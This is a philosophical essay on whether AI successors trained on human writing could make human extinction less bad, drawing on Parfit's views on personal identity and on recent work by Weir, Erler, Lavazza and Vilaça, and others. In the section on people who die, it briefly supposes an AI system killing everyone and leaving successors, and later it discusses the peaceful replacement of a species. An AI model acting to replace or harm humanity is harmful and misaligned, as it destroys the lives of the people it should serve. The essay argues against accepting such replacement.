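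Relation R does not make a person's survival good from everyone's point of view. A woman's psychological links to whoever wakes up in her bed tomorrow give her a special reason to care about that person's toothache, but they don't give her neighbour one. To show that such links make it good from everyone's point of view that humanity continues, someone would have to argue that long chains of them are valuable in themselves, perhaps in the way that some people value ancient forests. Parfit's arguments about division and teletransportation do not attempt this.

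The links between humans and AI successors could more plausibly support partial concern, like the concern people have for their families or countries. We might reasonably care more about machines that had learned from us than about alien machines that had not. But still having one thing we are partial to does not usually make it less bad to lose another. Parents whose daughter dies do not find her death less terrible because they still have a son.

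Self-concern is unusual because one good continuer is enough to satisfy it. On Parfit's view, the traveller loses little when the scanner destroys his body, since his Replica carries on. The extended argument relies on the same idea about humanity's future, that good enough successors could take the place of humans. This would make sense if each human had a successor related to her as the Replica is to the traveller, but systems trained on text are not related to anyone in that way.

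### People who die and people who are never born

Most of us think a woman can reasonably accept a painful operation now for better health later, because she will get the benefit. Operating on her for the sake of someone else's health would be quite different. Critics of utilitarianism say it overlooks this difference because it adds up benefits and burdens regardless of who receives them. This objection, known as the separateness of persons, seems to apply to anyone who weighs the psychological links that survive replacement against the lives that end.

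Parfit thought reductionism weakened the objection, because if the unity of a life is less deep than we supposed, it is less likely to explain why we may trade burdens for benefits within a life but not between lives. Steuwer answers that we could just as well extend principles of fairness to the different parts of one life instead, so that a young man would have to be fairer to his older self. He concludes that the separateness of persons does not depend on whether identity or Relation R is what matters. Adams (1989) also disagrees strongly with Parfit's case for a more impersonal ethics, including the practical lessons Parfit drew from reductionism.

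Steuwer's conclusion seems right about replacement, even if we grant that compensation follows Relation R. If an AI system killed everyone but first made a perfect copy of each victim's mind and gave the copies long and happy lives, Parfit could say that each victim had something about as good as survival. But if the system killed everyone and only trained successors on human writing, a bus driver in Lagos who died at forty would lose perhaps forty years of life, and nobody who lived later would have more than a few of her beliefs. The billions of human beliefs that the successors held between them would not compensate her.

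A utilitarian could still argue that the successors' happiness outweighs the victims' deaths, but this argument would depend on how happy the successors were. It would be just as strong for equally happy machines that had learned nothing from us.

The people who would have been born if humans had continued are not victims in the same sense, because they never exist. Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* imagines that we could all live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. Everyone chooses this, and human history ends when they die. Some pessimists would see nothing bad in this because they think most lives contain too much suffering. Parfit finds their view less plausible now than in earlier centuries, because our successors could prevent most of that suffering. Some optimists would not regret the end of history either,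 and might say that it is worse for nobody, since people who never exist miss nothing.

We can extend Parfit's case by supposing that the last humans leave AI successors who know all of human history. If the end of human history would have been bad because there would be no more good lives, successors with good lives could make up for this even if they had learned nothing from humans. Continuity would help only if the end would have been bad because no one would carry on human beliefs and plans.

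### Whether humanity's survival could matter in itself

Mark Johnston objects to Parfit that small facts can matter because of the larger fact they make up. This suggests that we may have been wrong to look for value in the links and in individual lives. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, gives the example of a painting, which can be valuable for its own sake even though the paint and canvas are not. Someone might similarly hold that humanity's survival matters in itself, and that raising and teaching children matters partly because that survival consists in such things.

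Parfit's reply uses a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. The patient's being alive just consists in his heart and other organs still working. Suppose we agree that his heartbeat is not good in itself, for him or anyone else. Parfit thinks it would then be irrational to claim that it is good because it allows us to call him "alive". That would be to treat language as more important than reality. He thinks many people make this mistake about patients who asked in advance for doctors to stop their hearts in such a condition. They object that this would be killing, and treat that word as decisive.

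Parfit limited this reasoning to cases where the larger fact only redescribes the smaller ones. Hidalgo reports Johnston's reply that persons are not such a case, because we cannot learn from the concept of a person alone that persons consist only of bodies and mental events. We also need evidence about whether souls exist, as Parfit accepted. Hidalgo thinks this reply defeats Parfit's version of the argument, and he instead uses a more radical Buddhist form of reductionism to defend the conclusion that identity is not what matters.

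Johnston's answer is much weaker when applied to humanity, because hardly anyone thinks that humanity might have a soul. Parfit's principle therefore seems easier to defend for humanity than for persons.

If Johnston were right about humanity, psychological links would matter only when they made up humanity's survival, so links to AI successors would matter only if the successors really were humanity, which many people deny. But according to Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Johnston thinks that a patient who is about to divide can reasonably extend his self-concern to the two resulting people because the case is so bizarre. We could likewise extend our concern for humanity to AI successors if humans were about to die out anyway. Unlike the patient, though, people who can still have children have an ordinary future to prefer.

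### The Extreme and Moderate Claims

How much concern could carry over to AI successors depends on how much Relation R matters in a person's own case. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considered the Extreme Claim, that if reductionism is true, nobody has any reason to be specially concerned about their own future, and the Moderate Claim, that Relation R gives us a reason for special concern even without a further fact of personal identity. He thought both were defensible. He later wrote that psychological continuity and connectedness are most of what matters, but that they matter less than people think identity does.

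In *What Matters in Survival* (2021), Douglas Ehring goes further than the Extreme Claim by defending "Survival Nihilism", the view that no relation to a future person gives anyone a basic reason for prudential concern. The Extreme Claim leaves open that having souls would have given us such a reason, but Ehring's view seems to rule this out. He accepts that people are motivated by such concern and may have indirect reasons for it. For example, a father might have a reason to look after his health because his children depend on him.

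These bleaker views undermine the case for AI successors, even though they make the loss of humanity's future seem smaller. The case assumes that links to the future provide what matters in survival. If nobody has reason for special concern about any future person, those links do not provide it for persons, and an analogy with persons cannot show that they provide it for humanity. We might still regret extinction because of the deaths, or because nobody would enjoy anything again, but continuity would not make up for either.

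The argument has a better chance under the Moderate Claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss of psychological links accounts for a tenth of what makes extinction bad, and that deaths and missing good lives account for the rest. If we can add these parts together, successors who kept every link would remove a tenth of the badness, and successors who kept half would remove about a twentieth. Continuity could make replacement much less bad than extinction only if the links accounted for a large share of the badness. Parfit held that the links matter less than people thought identity did, which gives us no reason to expect a large share.

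### A dilemma for transhumanists

Transhumanists hope that technology will let people live much longer and better lives, perhaps as uploads or with artificial brains. Weir argues that their usual case relies on two incompatible views of personal identity. When they explain why we should want to become "posthumans", they appeal to our fear of death and our hopes for our own futures. Nick Bostrom, for example, signed his "Letter from Utopia" as "Your Possible Future Self". If Parfit is right, this appeal makes sense only if there is a deep fact about whether the happy posthuman is you. But when transhumanists explain how we could become posthumans, they say that a person is a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, which a computer could preserve. This reductionist view makes it possible to survive as a posthuman but also makes such survival less worth wanting.

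A transhumanist could accept reductionism and still insist that survival is as valuable as ever. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces. This person should start valuing such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Sosa thinks that if survival turns out to be a kind of psychological continuity, we should likewise value that continuity as much as we valued survival. Weir replies with the example of someone who prizes amethyst because he believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is only violet quartz, he can reasonably value it less. Reductionism is more like the discovery about amethyst, because it corrects a mistaken belief about what survival is.

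The other option is to keep the deep fact and argue that people would survive uploading anyway. David Chalmers imagines replacing a brain 1% at a time with silicon circuits that do the same work. If the person survives the first step, he presumably survives the others, which are almost identical. Weir answers that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced with Lego, but not all of it. Unlike Lego, the circuits do the work of the tissue they replace, but Chalmers can't assume that this preserves the person, because that is what he wanted to show.

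Transhumanists could also stop appealing to personal survival and value psychological continuity for its own sake. Weir doubts that this would interest many people, and says he would rather live on through having children and writing philosophy articles. He adds that anyone who values continuity has reason to prefer enhancements that change people as little as possible.

The dilemma may be less damaging than Weir thinks. If reductionism makes uploading less desirable, it also makes waking up tomorrow less desirable. Someone who accepts reductionism and still wants to wake up tomorrow has a similar reason to want a faithful upload, provided the upload would be conscious. Transhumanists would have to drop some of their rhetoric about the tragedy of death, but they could still say that uploading is better than dying.

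Weir's dilemma concerns individuals, but a similar one applies to humanity. If humanity's survival consists only in inherited beliefs, plans and traits, machines might be able to provide it, but then it is hard to believe that losing it is most of what makes extinction terrible. If humanity's survival is precious because of something more, such as human lives or the kinship between generations, machines that have inherited only our thoughts cannot provide it. Someone who takes comfort in the idea that humanity will live on through AI must assume both that machines can provide this survival and that it would make up for most of what extinction destroys.

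The comparison with amethyst applies less well to humanity, since most people who dread human extinction already don't believe in a deep fact about humanity. Weir's point about conservative change still applies, so people who value the links for their own sake should want successors as much like us as possible. This conflicts with the common hope among those who welcome AI successors that the successors will be far better than we are. A successor could learn a great deal while keeping all our beliefs, but one with much better judgement would presumably reject many of them, along with many of our values.

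### Successors who feel nothing

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose AI successors as a fallback in case a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, brings humans close to extinction. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a humanoid robot to replace her sick daughter by learning to behave exactly like her. Robots could similarly study particular people and learn their voices, tastes and affections, and their makers could give them a person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. The result would be psychological continuity "at least in functional terms", meaning that the robot's states would have the same functions as the person's.

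Lavazza and Vilaça want the successors to be rational and averse to harming others, without humanity's antisocial tendencies. This might well produce a better society, but it would weaken the continuity, because a person's bad temper is as much a part of her character as her kindness.

They think such robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are. Since they regard sentient beings as the main source of value in the universe, they admit the robots would preserve only part of the value that extinction would destroy. But they argue that even unconscious successors could act morally, as Klara does when she gives up a component she needs in the hope of saving the girl. The successors might also use their knowledge to start life again from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us.

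If the successors could restart life, that ability would make them valuable in roughly the way a seed bank is, mostly because of the conscious beings who might come later. Inherited memories would add little to this value, since a machine that knew enough biology could restart life without them.

In his reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler accepts that the idea of unconscious successors being psychologically continuous with us is coherent, though it relies on disputed assumptions. Humans don't have an unbroken stream of consciousness either. If we can define beliefs, desires and memories by their function, a chain of these states could continue in a machine that felt nothing. Some goods, such as knowledge or the satisfaction of desires, might also be possible without experience.

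Erler doubts that these goods would be worth much. He thinks few of us would choose to live far longer if we had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, completely unaware of what we were doing. He thinks this even if we could acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, play the piano brilliantly, or finish a novel that death would otherwise have interrupted, though nobody would ever consciously read it. He has similar doubts about a world where unconscious machines keep advancing science and art with no conscious observer to notice.

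The sleepwalker example is convincing, and it is a problem for the extended argument because the sleepwalker keeps the psychological links. He has his old beliefs and habits, and he carries out plans he made while awake. If we would still not want his extra years, links without experience do not give us what we want from survival. They also leave little reason for special concern, since nothing in his future will hurt or please him.

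Whether AI successors would be conscious therefore matters, and research in 2025 and 2026 has not settled it. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published tests of two leading theories of consciousness on human volunteers, and the results challenged important claims of both. That year, Anthropic reported that when its researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity, the model could sometimes detect and name it. This suggests that the model has some ability to monitor its own states, but not that it feels anything. Early in 2026, researchers at Rethink Priorities combined evidence from many views of consciousness and concluded that it counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively.

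We may not be able to find out whether AI successors are conscious by asking them. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner that includes questions about reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies. If a machine understood these ideas without ever having encountered human discussion of them, that might be evidence that it was conscious. But Lavazza and Vilaça point out that advanced language models could easily pass, and these models have been trained on countless human discussions of experience. The more AI successors inherit from human writing, the less we can learn from their reports about whether they are conscious.

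### Reasons for caring that do not rest on Relation R

Even if psychological links are not what matters in humanity's survival, they could affect other reasons for wanting humanity to continue. *Would it be bad if humanity were to become extinct?*, a post on Oxford's Uehiro ethics blog, suggests that much of the harm of extinction comes from interrupting our projects. Its author compares a future in which an asteroid wipes us out in 300 years with one in which humans gradually disappear by interbreeding with aliens. The second seems much better, even if the asteroid kills everyone painlessly. In a third future, humans die out, but alien archaeologists recover our knowledge and culture, which become part of a "galactic" conversation. The author likes this less than interbreeding but does not consider it a catastrophe.

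A commenter objected that the asteroid is worse only because it is bad for the people it kills. The author replied that collective projects matter somewhat in themselves, so something would be lost even if everyone died happily at a great age. This seems plausible, and it gives continuity a larger role than any other reason for wanting humanity to continue. If AI successors continued our research into the origin of the universe, that research would not have been in vain.

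But many human projects do not work like this. Doctors want to cure malaria so that people will stop dying of it, and AI successors who found a cure after the last human had died would not have achieved what the doctors wanted. Parents want to see their own children grow up. Even where successors could finish the work, their links to us might not be essential. If aliens had answered our questions about the universe before they met us, those questions would still have been answered, even though our own curiosity might have achieved nothing.

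Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argued in 2020 that extinction could also wrong people in the past. Many of our ancestors gave up their comfort, health or lives for later generations. On their view, letting humanity end would make those sacrifices less worthwhile and so wrong the people who made them, even if everyone alive freely agreed to it and nobody alive was wronged. One could object that the dead have no claim on us, or that we don't owe our ancestors the future they wanted when their aims were cruel.

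If we have obligations to past people for their sacrifices, continuity could help to fulfil some of them. A scientist who ruined her health to finish a star catalogue might have been content for any intelligent being to use it. But a man who died defending his village presumably died for the children there and their descendants, and AI successors would not be those people even if they remembered his name and admired his courage. Each obligation depends on whom the sacrifice was meant to benefit, and they need not be the ones who inherit the most beliefs.

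Nina Panickssery opposes replacement for a simpler reason. In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), she says she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar qualities. She would not let anyone sterilize or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. If extinction were almost inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy AI successor, but she rejects the idea that we should choose this because the successor would be better. One reader answered that biology also gives us an urge to hurt our opponents, which we work hard to suppress. This shows that a biological origin is not enough to justify a preference, but not that there is anything wrong with preferring one's own family.

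Panickssery accepts very gradual change if each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next, which is how she thinks of our evolution from apes. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over. Her objection might remain even if the llamas had learned everything they knew from the chimpanzees, because the llamas would still have replaced them.

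The gradual change that Panickssery accepts has the same structure as Parfit's psychological continuity, because it requires only that neighbouring generations approve of each other. The first generation might still be horrified by the last. She could reply that she cares about every generation for its own sake, not just as a step towards a later one. This is a good reply, but it also shows that her view depends little on what the last generation inherits from the first.

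Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, thinks that what we should count as human survival depends on why we care about it. He imagines a future without human organisms but with billions of minds running on computers, all derived from scans of people and still much like us. Most of us would not regard this as ordinary extinction. If we care about humanity because we want to conserve valuable things that already exist, we should probably look for successors whose minds and bodies resemble ours, and exclude radically alien descendants. On this view, continuity alone would not be enough, since an unbroken chain can still lead to something alien. Connectedness would matter more, though resemblance would count even if the successors had not inherited it from us.

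Others may care mainly about the values that will govern the future. On this view, it would not matter if our descendants became very different from us, as long as their values changed for good reasons. Mogensen suggests that our present values, though no doubt badly mistaken, may be the best available starting point, because the alternatives are the indifference of nature and the unknown values of some other species. Inheriting our values would then be useful as a means to a good future, but successors could also inherit our faults. Mogensen notes that our abysmal treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat digital minds, and successors who had learned that attitude from us might apply it to one another.
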